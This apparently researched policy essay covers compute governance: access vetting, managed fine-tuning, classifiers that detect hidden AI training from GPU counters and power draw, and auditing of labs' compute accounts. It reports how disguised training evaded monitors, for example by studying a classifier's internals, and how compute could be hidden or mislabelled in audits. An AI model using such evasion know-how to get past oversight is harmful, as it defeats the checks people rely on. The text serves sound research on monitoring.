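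The bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but it had not cleared the Senate by mid-November (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*). Unless the Senate passes it before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly, so it might leave gaps even if it passed.

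Comparable rules elsewhere are scarce. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train the largest models. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, which California adopted a year later, contains no such requirement. The EU's AI Act places obligations on those who make and deploy AI systems, but renting out chips does not by itself trigger them. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use. This would show where the chips are but not who uses them.

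### Admission by vetted status

Another approach is to decide in advance which organisations to trust. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, does this for access to models. It sets up a classified government test of AI models' cyber abilities. It also asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to examine any model that reaches a classified threshold before they release it to "trusted partners", who get it ahead of everyone else. The scheme covers models, not accelerators, but the operators of a public cluster would also have to decide whom to admit.

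The order gives no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this prevents anyone from properly assessing whether an organisation qualifies. It also criticises the arrangement for testing models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

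The Federation proposes a separate remedy for each problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function each organisation performs. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the standards for testing models. Many of these centres already have secure facilities, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

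The Federation's model is FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services. An outside assessor examines the service, and a federal agency makes the final decision. The same division would suit a shared cluster, where a panel could rely on an assessor's report about a team's security instead of inspecting the team.

Criteria based on function could also help independent evaluators. The order's early access is aimed at firms that run critical infrastructure and need time to fix their defences, and an evaluation charity might not count as one. Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access to AI and treat auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) as a separate class who need access in both of the upper tiers. A cluster's operator could adopt this idea by, for example, admitting a team that names its owners, shows that it can protect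 model weights, makes one person responsible for the work and accepts a new review every year.

If an operator publishes its criteria for access, dishonest applicants will know what to prepare for. When banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers began splitting their deposits to stay under the threshold. But faking a secure facility and a record of careful work is harder than splitting a deposit. An operator could publish its requirements but keep private the signs that would lead it to investigate someone.

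### Managed fine-tuning

In a managed fine-tuning service, the provider controls the chips. The customer uploads training examples, the provider runs the training and keeps the resulting weights, and the customer uses the new model through an interface. The provider can therefore see the training data, which a company that rents out bare chips normally can't.

The provider can check who the customer is, screen the examples before training, test the model afterwards and withdraw it later. But because harmless examples can also weaken a model's safeguards, screening only the data will miss some attacks. The provider should also compare how often the model refuses harmful requests before and after training, which takes only inference on a set of test prompts. A full cyber evaluation would make sense only for large jobs.

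The same screening can obstruct evaluators, because worst-case fine-tuning uses the material that a good filter would block. The service would need an exception for vetted teams, with a record of each use. Evaluators may also be reluctant to upload private test questions to a developer, which could train its next model on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes hardware features that might eventually let a customer prove facts about a job without revealing the data, but nobody had fully validated them for this purpose when the paper was published.

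The 2024 paper's definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models, and it is unclear whether it covers managed fine-tuning. A law that copied this definition could require identity checks from companies that rent out chips but not from managed fine-tuning services, where the provider can see the most.

Managed services can't control people who run an open-weight model on ordinary chips rented elsewhere. A public cluster can at least prevent such uncontrolled use of its own machines by making managed fine-tuning the default and giving direct control of the hardware only to vetted teams. A commercial cloud company that did the same would probably lose customers to competitors unless the law required all of them to do it.

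## Can an observer tell what a chip is being used for?

A company that rents out bare chips normally can't see its customers' code or data, but it can measure how hard the chips are working. Several studies in 2026 tested whether such measurements show what a chip is doing, even when the user tries to hide it. The measurements usually distinguish training from other work. This is less useful for governing dangerous capabilities, because an evaluator and an attacker may both be training a model.

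### What the signals show

Nvidia's chips report their own utilisation, memory use, temperature, clock speed and power draw. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read these counters once a second and report that doing so did not measurably slow the work. A current probe clamped around a chip's power cable can take millions of readings a second, but it measures only the current. A meter on a building's electricity supply measures the combined power draw of everything inside.

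Traffic between chips is another possible signal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes devices that would intercept this traffic and compare it with the work the operator has declared. The devices would capture the data itself, so someone would have to analyse it under strict confidentiality. The paper lists designing such devices, or finding suitable existing ones, as an open problem.

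Training leaves a different trace from inference because it involves more stages. The chip first passes text through the model, as in inference, then makes a backward pass to work out how each weight should change, and finally changes the weights in the optimiser update. The speed of the chip's memory limits this last stage, so the arithmetic units are less busy and the power draw dips briefly. The pattern repeats at every training step.

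When many chips train one model together, they pause at each step to exchange results, so the cluster's power draw rises and falls roughly once a second. A service answering live requests doesn't show this regular pattern, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

The pattern over time matters more than any single reading. Rahman and Tajdari compared the amounts of arithmetic and memory traffic in 286 non-training configurations on an H100. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range typical of training.

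### The chip's own counters

For their main experiment, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine counters on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop GPU to the B200. They ran 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. A table in the paper lists only 16 non-AI workloads. The 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours.

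They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to label each 30-second window as training or not. On runs it had not been trained on, it labeled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It caught 98.9 percent of the windows that showed training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. These figures include disguised runs, but the classifier had been trained on similar disguises.

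Disguises the classifier had not been trained on were harder to detect. Over five rounds, the researchers alternated between devising ways to hide training and improving the classifier, producing 20 families of disguise. The classifier caught every case of a disguise once it had been trained on examples of it. A classifier trained only on ordinary work missed one family completely and caught another only 6 percent of the time. When trained on the other families, it averaged 92.2 percent on the family left out, but five of the 20 were below 90 percent. The lowest, at 42.6 percent, came from a round in which the evader could study the classifier's internals.

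An operator who uses such a tool should therefore keep its details private and update it often. Larger jobs are easier to catch, since detection stayed at 99.6 percent or higher for disguised training spread over several GPUs, though the largest machine in the study had only eight.

The results also assume that nobody has falsified the counter readings. This is reasonable when a cluster's operator monitors its users, because the operator controls the software that reads the counters, but not when a regulator monitors the operator, who could report false readings.

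### The current in the power cable

An outside inspector can avoid that problem by bringing their own instrument. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. The traces covered 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, including the idle chip.

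Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. Labelling every trace as training would have been 55 percent accurate. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95 percent when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so a much slower and cheaper instrument might be enough.

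They also recorded 680 traces disguised in four ways. A classifier that had seen only ordinary traces caught between 30 and 74 percent of the hardest kind. Training the classifier on the other three kinds raised this to between 48 and 88 percent, and adding a rule that checks for the optimiser update raised it to at least 98 percent. For the other disguises, the improved classifier caught at least 99 percent without the rule.

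Disguise also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. At the upper end, the job takes about 3.3 times as long. The $50 biothreat fine-tuning would cost about $160, which is still too little to deter anyone. If the same slowdown applied to the $2.7 million example of reinforcement learning on long hacking attempts, the cost would rise to almost $9 million.

The experiment's inference traces cover only prompt processing, not text generation, and this gap matters for evaluators.

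### Comparing the current with a declaration

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different approach. The operator declares what a chip will be doing, the inspector records the chip's supply current during that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current stops matching the recording. The monitor needs no examples of training or of disguised workloads.

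The declared work was text generation, prompt reading and idling, all on one H200 with a small, 168-million-parameter model. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden in declared inference, typically after three seconds.

It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The remaining half hour of text generation is too short to establish a false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms in that half hour, the true rate could be as high as six an hour.

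An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. Non-AI programs set it off, as did a run that performed the training steps but discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish guilt.

The monitor also depends heavily on the original recording. If the inspector forgets to record one kind of declared work, the monitor raises constant false alarms, so the mistake is obvious. Other flaws in the recording can prevent the monitor from raising an alarm during training. Kimpson therefore recommends that the inspector control the recording and regularly test the monitor with work that should set it off. The recordings should also cover several days. In a rough check, a monitor that relied on a recording from a single session flagged 29 percent of the text generation recorded on other days.

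This approach would suit a partition that runs a few standard evaluations on hosted models. It would be much harder to use on a public cluster where hundreds of projects change their software every week. Kimpson did not test how the reference grows with the number of declared workloads.

Kimpson also ran two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on the new recordings. The one hardened against disguises labelled all the ordinary prompt reading as training. The other made this mistake only 2.4 percent of the time, but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. A multiple-choice test consists almost entirely of reading prompts, so honest evaluators could be among the first to have their work wrongly flagged as training.

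### Metering a whole building

Clamping a probe to every chip would be impractical in a large data centre. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training in a building's total power draw. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows.

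Only one of the eight methods tested for hiding training substantially reduced detection. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73 percent of windows, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87 percent of the runs. In small-scale tests, this method required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train a model equally well.

The study used only simulated power data. The simulated building ran several small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background, whether or not it was hiding a large run. The study therefore shows that a power meter might reveal one dominant training run, but not that it could identify one project's fine-tuning on a cluster running many jobs.

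Power readings also set only a loose limit on how much calculation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a 16-bit arithmetic operation on an A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending partly on the numbers involved. One kilowatt-hour of computing energy could therefore support between 1.6 × 10^18 and 3.3 × 10^18 operations.

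In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's capacity in the number format the operator had declared. The team showed that at least 41 percent could be hidden in practice. Further checks and assumptions reduced the worst case to 5.9 percent, but some depend on observing the chip's clock speed independently, which no inspector can yet do.

### How many flags would be right

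Suppose users of a cluster declare 10,000 jobs as evaluation, and 50 of them are really training. An operator checks them all with a classifier that is right 97 percent of the time, for both kinds of job:

correct flags = 0.97 × 50 = 48.5

false flags = 0.03 × 9,950 = 298.5

share of flags that are correct = 48.5 / (48.5 + 298.5) ≈ 14 percent

About six out of seven flagged users would have done nothing wrong, because honest jobs outnumber hidden training jobs by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. Accuracy alone is a poor measure, since a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.5 percent accurate.

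The example assumes the same error rate for both kinds of job, but the 97 percent figure in Gargiulo and Kulp's study doesn't establish that. Rahman and Tajdari report the two rates separately, and the table shows what those rates would imply, along with some variations.

| Training caught | Honest jobs flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3% | 49 | 299 | 14% |
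| 98.9% (Rahman and Tajdari) | 3.06% | 49 | 304 | 14% |
| 42.6% (their hardest disguise) | 3.06% | 21 | 304 | 7% |
| 98.9% | 0.1% | 49 | 10 | 83% |

Reducing false alarms therefore matters far more than catching the last few training jobs. The operator can reduce them by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a job, but it will then miss more training.

The operator can also watch each job for longer. The published error rates apply to short windows, and a 20-hour job contains 2,400 windows of 30 seconds. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, an honest job would produce about 73 flagged windows, so the operator needs a rule for combining them. Kimpson's monitor, for example, waits until three of five consecutive windows look wrong. Longer observation helps less if the errors have a common cause, because a program that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the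 next.

Even if only 14 percent of the flags were right, they would be useful for deciding where to look. They would narrow 10,000 jobs to about 350 and miss only one or two of the 50 undeclared training jobs. If each flag took an hour to investigate, one person would need about nine weeks. A funded operator could manage that, as long as it responded to a flag by asking a question and not by automatically suspending the job. Concentrating on riskier groups of jobs would make more of the flags right. If one job in ten in such a group were undeclared training, 78 percent of the flags would be right.

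### What the label leaves out

Most evaluation is inference and most fine-tuning is training, so a classifier can usually tell them apart. Reinforcement learning is the main exception because the model spends much of its time writing the attempts it will learn from. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) found that this writing took 49 to 58 percent of the time in each training step, and cites other measurements of over 90 percent. Developers generate these attempts with the same kind of software they use to serve finished models.

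*Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) tested one setting in which each step took about 134 seconds of generating text and 31 seconds of training. An observer who saw only 30 seconds of the text generation would correctly label it inference, but could wrongly conclude that the job involved no training. If the model were learning from hacking attempts that lasted hours, the gap between updates could also be hours.

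None of the three experiments on individual chips included reinforcement learning among its ordinary training jobs, which is a serious omission because this kind of fine-tuning can use a lot of compute. Very small jobs are also hard to identify because they fill so few windows. The hundred-example fine-tuning run described earlier would take less than a minute and fill only one or two.

Evaluation can also look like training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham warn that a large batch of tests may produce a regular cycle in the power draw, because the chips repeat the same operations in sync.

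Even a perfect classifier would not reveal the purpose of training or inference work. An agent that attacks AISI's simulated network could put the same load on a chip as one that attacks a real company. The two agents differ in what they are connected to, which doesn't affect the chip's power draw.

A classifier also can't confirm that a particular test took place. A developer required to run a biological evaluation before releasing a model could instead run any other inference job of similar size and leave much the same trace. Baker and colleagues treat checking evaluation results as a separate task from accounting for a data centre's use. The inspector has to establish which model, data and code the developer used, and can't do that from power readings.

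### Hardware that could show more

Some proposed hardware would provide stronger evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and rated how close each was to use. These are the ones most relevant to identifying or verifying work on a chip:

| Mechanism | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage and billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Usable now |
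| Workload classification | Whether a job is training | Usable now with cooperative users, near-term against disguise |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is doing heavy computing | Usable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI |
| Physical inspection | What equipment is on site and how staff use it | Usable now |
| Counters for operations, built into the chip | How much calculation took place | Needs research and development |
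| Trusted execution environment | Which code ran, and with what result | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared training run produced a given model | Needs research and development |
| Training that starts only when several parties approve | That no single party launched the run alone | Speculative |

When Ansari wrote, nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate disguise. Later studies have begun to do so, but on at most eight real chips at a time, so "near-term" still seems a fair rating.

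The trusted execution environment would be the most useful mechanism for dangerous-capability work. It is a protected area that hides code and data even from the machine's owner and can produce a signed statement of what ran inside it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove to a regulator that it ran a specified evaluation on a specified model and got a certain score, without revealing the model's weights.

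Nvidia's H100 already has such an environment, with secret keys fused into the chip at manufacture. But according to Ansari, existing versions did not support jobs spread over several GPUs, which rules out the largest models. Researchers have also repeatedly broken similar protections on Intel processors. Nor would a signed statement show that the evaluation was any good, because a test with a token budget far too small to bring out the model's abilities would produce an equally valid signature.

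Operation counters would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips had them. Older chips would still be in use, and many of them could run the kinds of fine-tuning that need less compute.

Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get around monitoring based on chips and sensors until there is substantial progress on the open research problems. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The proposals also focus on projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas a dangerous fine-tuning project might involve two or three people and a few servers.

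Koopmanschap and Barten propose that, under international agreements, inspectors have hardware switched off if they can't establish what it is doing. The operator of a shared cluster can take the milder step of pausing the job and asking its owner to show what is running. A user who refuses loses access to the chips. An honest evaluator is delayed by perhaps a few hours, provided the job can resume where it stopped.

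## How can compute accounts be audited?

A power reading can show that a chip is training a model, but not which model, on what data or for whom. A developer's own records can contain all of this, but because the developer writes them, an auditor has to check that they cover every chip and that the job labels are right. Anthropic published figures from such records in September 2026, and two researchers proposed a full accounting scheme two months later.

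### A scheme for logging and disclosure

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want outsiders to be able to confirm that a company has slowed down by moving compute away from work that makes its models more capable. In their scheme, the company first logs all its compute use in one database, in GPU-hours. Every entry gives the chip type and the time window, and the other fields depend on the work:

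| Kind of work | Who ran it | What else the company records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code, datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started |
| Serving customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal inference | An internal access key | The same, plus any research jobs it launched |
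| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, tokens, and the workloads it watches |

The links between jobs let an auditor trace an experiment started by an AI agent back to its origin. The question about training closes a loophole that AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes, in which a developer could have an outside company use the developer's model to generate training data and send the data back. The developer would be running the model for a customer, but the compute would still help build the next model.

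The company then converts all the hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, which can change the result a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which makes Nvidia's GB200 worth 2.53 H100s and Amazon's Trainium2 about 0.66. If a company spent 1,000 chip-hours on capability work with GB200s and 1,000 on safety work with Trainium2s, safety work would be half of the total before conversion and only 21 percent after. Dean and Larsen recommend that the company publish its conversion ratios.

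Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the work into capability and non-capability compute. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that capability work is hard to define precisely, but think the exact line matters little as long as nobody can substantially improve models with compute classed as non-capability. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and racks that haven't entered service.

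Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the result. In Dean and Larsen's example, the split is:

- 64 percent capability research and development
- 19 percent serving customers
- 2 percent serving customers where the output later feeds into training
- 4 percent classifiers that check for misuse
- 4 percent non-capability research and development
- 7 percent idle

An outside auditor would verify the report, which would also explain the method, estimate the error rate, list discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements are penalized, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation.

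They don't think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They single out two loopholes that companies could use without explicit deception: using compute outside the accounts and labelling capability work as something else. They estimate that with additional measures, an auditor could hold the error to about 6 percent even with that incentive to cheat.

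Whether a 6 percent error is acceptable depends on what the audit is meant to measure. In one illustration, pacing cuts capability work from 66 to 20 percent of compute, and an error of six percentage points couldn't hide a change that large. But that error is larger than the 4 percent of compute assigned to non-capability research, so auditors would learn little about how much safety work took place.

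### Do the hours add up?

The simplest check is that the company has accounted for every chip:

installed chips × hours in the period = logged chip-hours + idle chip-hours

A company with 10,000 chips has 3.36 million chip-hours in two weeks. If it logs 3.05 million and reports 200,000 idle, 110,000 are unaccounted for, equivalent to about 330 chips running the whole time. The auditor should do this calculation separately for each chip type, before any conversion, so that a favourable conversion ratio can't hide a gap.

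Someone other than the company has to supply the count of installed chips. This is relatively easy for OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of their hardware, because the cloud companies that rent it to them have invoices. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a possible audit of a cloud provider. The provider would gather its allocation logs and billing records for each customer, convert the chip time into FLOP and report the total twice a year to the US Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor.

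The proposal is meant to enforce limits on restricted foreign customers, but its records would also let an auditor check a developer's log. Chip-hours are better than FLOP for this check because FLOP estimates depend on reported utilisation. If utilisation is reported as 20 percent when it is really 40, the customer's compute appears to be half its true amount, even if every chip is reported.

An account can balance and still be false if a company rents extra chips from a provider the auditor doesn't know about, because both sides of the equation leave them out. The proposal for cloud audits has the same weakness, and would need providers to share information about their customers. A company could also report busy chips as idle. Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, which supply about 400 million H100-hours in two weeks. Overstating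 idle time by one percentage point would hide about 4 million of those hours, more than eight times the 470,000 hours needed in the example of reinforcement learning on long hacking attempts. Power readings would help detect this, since an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one.

### Are the labels right?

Checking every label would take too long at a company that runs thousands of jobs, so Dean and Larsen use a random sample of 30 projects. They weight the sample by compute, so a project that used ten times as many hours is ten times as likely to be picked on each draw. This makes it hard for a company to hide one large mislabelled project among hundreds of small, correctly labelled ones.

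If a fraction m of the compute in the non-capability category is really capability work, and a reviewer recognises it on sight, the chance of finding at least one such project is:

1 − (1 − m)^30

If an auditor makes 30 random draws from a compute account, weighted by compute, the chance of finding at least one mislabelled entry is about 79 percent when 5 percent of the compute is mislabelled, and 96 percent when 10 percent is. At 1 percent, the chance falls to 26 percent, and the auditor would need about 300 draws to raise it to 95 percent. A clean sample doesn't rule out substantial mislabelling, because even with 9.5 percent of the compute mislabelled, 30 draws would miss all of it one time in 20.

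Reviewers won't recognise every mislabelled project from a description, particularly if the company wrote it. If they spot only half of them, m has to be 10 percent to give the 79 percent chance. Repeated reviews help if a company mislabels work all year. Even if m is only 1 percent, reviewers would almost certainly find at least one mislabelled project over 26 fortnightly reports, provided they recognise the ones they draw.

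There is no such repetition for a single dangerous fine-tuning job. The next table assumes Anthropic's estimated fleet and the 4 percent share of compute for non-capability research in Dean and Larsen's example. Together, these give about 16 million H100-hours per report. Each job is one of the earlier examples, hidden in that category under a harmless name.

| Hidden job | H100-hours | Chance that 30 draws include it |
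|---|---|---|
| Biothreat fine-tuning of a small model | 9 | About 1 in 60,000 |
| Reinforcement learning on short hacking attempts | 4,700 | 0.9% |
| Everything $1 million buys | 180,000 | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning on long hacking attempts | 470,000 | 59% |

Sampling jobs by compute is the right way to check a company-wide split, but it's close to useless for finding small jobs. An auditor concerned about dangerous capabilities should draw a second sample from jobs of any size that used particular datasets or produced modified weights. The log would make this possible because it records the code and data for each research job.

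### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic was the first developer to publish a split of this kind, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post also covers how much of the company's research AI performs and how well staff oversee AI agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work in a sample week, 13 to 20 July 2026. The share was about 12 percent within AI-driven research.

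Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". But the two figures are percentages of different totals, so they aren't the ends of a range, and neither total includes the compute that serves customers.

Anthropic calls the figures conservative because of how it labelled mixed work. If a job advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This is a sensible rule for a company that might otherwise be tempted to inflate its safety share, but it is looser than Dean and Larsen's. Take a made-up week in which research compute divides like this:

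| Work | Share | Anthropic's rule | Dean and Larsen's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 3% | Safety | Non-capability |
| Mostly safety, some capability gain | 3% | Safety | Capability |
| Equal benefit to both | 4% | Capability | Capability |
| Mostly or only capability | 90% | Capability | Capability |

The safety share would be 6 percent under Anthropic's rule and 3 percent under Dean and Larsen's. A company that counted everything with a substantial safety benefit could report 10 percent. Until developers agree on a rule, a difference between two companies' reported shares may reflect only how they treat mixed work.

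The labels also depend on judgement. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that telling safety research from capability research is harder than telling training from inference, and that legitimate safety research can advance capability. One week is also a short sample. Safety tests tend to cluster before a release, so the share could be much higher or lower a month later. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no standard method and that using AI to assess AI-generated work carries risks. The company also cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research needs experts more than chips.

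Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, offers a partial check in dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent served paying customers, and at least 66 percent, or $5.93 billion, went to training, research and internal use. If the July share of 6 percent held for the whole half-year and spending tracks chip time, safety work cost roughly $360 million. Either assumption could be wrong, but the estimate shows that even a small error in the 6 percent figure would amount to more money than most evaluators' budgets.

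The filing doesn't divide research spending into safety and capability. Gan quotes it as describing Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. An auditor therefore can't work out the split from the building or contract the chips belong to. The same chips can serve customers one day and train a model the next, so only the job records show how their hours were used.

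### Where evaluation and dangerous fine-tuning would appear

Dean and Larsen classify evaluations as internal inference, together with coding agents and the attempts that models generate during reinforcement learning. They then divide internal inference into capability and safety work. A test of whether a model can break into a network should normally count as safety work, unless the company uses the failures to decide what to train next. The two categories can be hard to tell apart in a log. One line of their sample log lists a research job of 12,400 hours on GB200s that runs a script called "evals.py" on a set of reinforcement-learning environments. From the name alone, it could be a safety test or ordinary model development.

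When an outside evaluator tests a closed model through the developer's interface, the requests arrive with an access key, as a customer's do. Under these definitions, they would probably count as serving customers, so giving evaluators generous access would not raise the developer's reported safety share.

Worst-case fine-tuning is harder to classify. OpenAI's project to build a worst-case version of gpt-oss was plainly safety work, but it involved training the model in new skills, so Dean and Larsen's rule, read literally, would count the whole project as capability research. A company under pressure to reduce that category might then cut its worst-case tests first. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) lists discouraging developers from reducing risks among the problems that accounting standards should avoid.

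A separate line in the accounts would deal with most of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking compute by stage of development, with evaluation as its own stage alongside pre-training, post-training, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. It rates the metric as moderately to highly feasible, because companies already track compute closely to control costs, and expects the categories to be the main difficulty. But a general evaluation line would include the routine benchmarks that researchers run on every new checkpoint, so dangerous-capability evaluation needs its own line. Worst-case fine-tuning should be listed beside it only when the weights stay in restricted storage.

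That line should be in GPU-hours rather than percentages. The six-pass cyber evaluation worked out earlier takes about 60,000 GPU-hours, or 0.015 percent of what Anthropic's estimated fleet supplies in two weeks. A report rounded to whole percentages would look the same whether the company ran the evaluation once, ten times or not at all.

### Estimates from outside

An outsider without access to the logs can still estimate how much hardware a developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025:

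| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, starting from the company's own statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It divides that power among different chips by assuming that OpenAI's mix resembles Nvidia's sales in each year. The mix matters a lot because newer chips do more computing per watt. Counting the rest of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090, so a megawatt runs about 690 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s and 1,210 if they are GB200s. As a check, Epoch AI separately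 estimated 1.64 million H100-equivalents from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion. The two methods agreed less well for 2024, when the spending method gave 506,000 and the power method 384,000.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Its power figure of 1.4 gigawatts comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. The figure is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute. Epoch AI offers several explanations for the mismatch, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, but doesn't choose among them. Cloud companies also run both developers' models for their own customers, and whether to count that compute could shift the estimates by 10 to 25 percent.

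The estimated range for Anthropic runs from 29 percent below the median to 44 percent above it. An auditor could use a range that wide to catch a company that left half its chips out of its accounts, but not one that left out a tenth. The estimates also don't show what the chips were used for. Epoch AI says that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, but that claim relies on reported figures about the company. Chip counts and power data couldn't have revealed the split.

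### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who can read the logs and talk to the staff can check compute accounts much better. When Anthropic published its figures, it said it would embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams. Their tasks would include monitoring the metrics in the post, one of which is compute allocation.

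AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR staff access like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. However freely assessors can publish, they can audit the compute log only if their scope includes it.

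Redactions can make an audit harder to check. In a separate project from 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

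The second reason is serious, but the missing evidence would help resolve a dispute over how much compute contributed to Anthropic's faster progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, although it called that number very uncertain. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. He uses researcher Ryan Greenblatt's model, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour, progress rises by a factor of 1.46, and doubling progress requires doubling research compute too. He therefore estimates that AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration. An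 audited record of research compute over time would narrow the disagreement without revealing any algorithms, even if it were published as an index rather than in absolute numbers.

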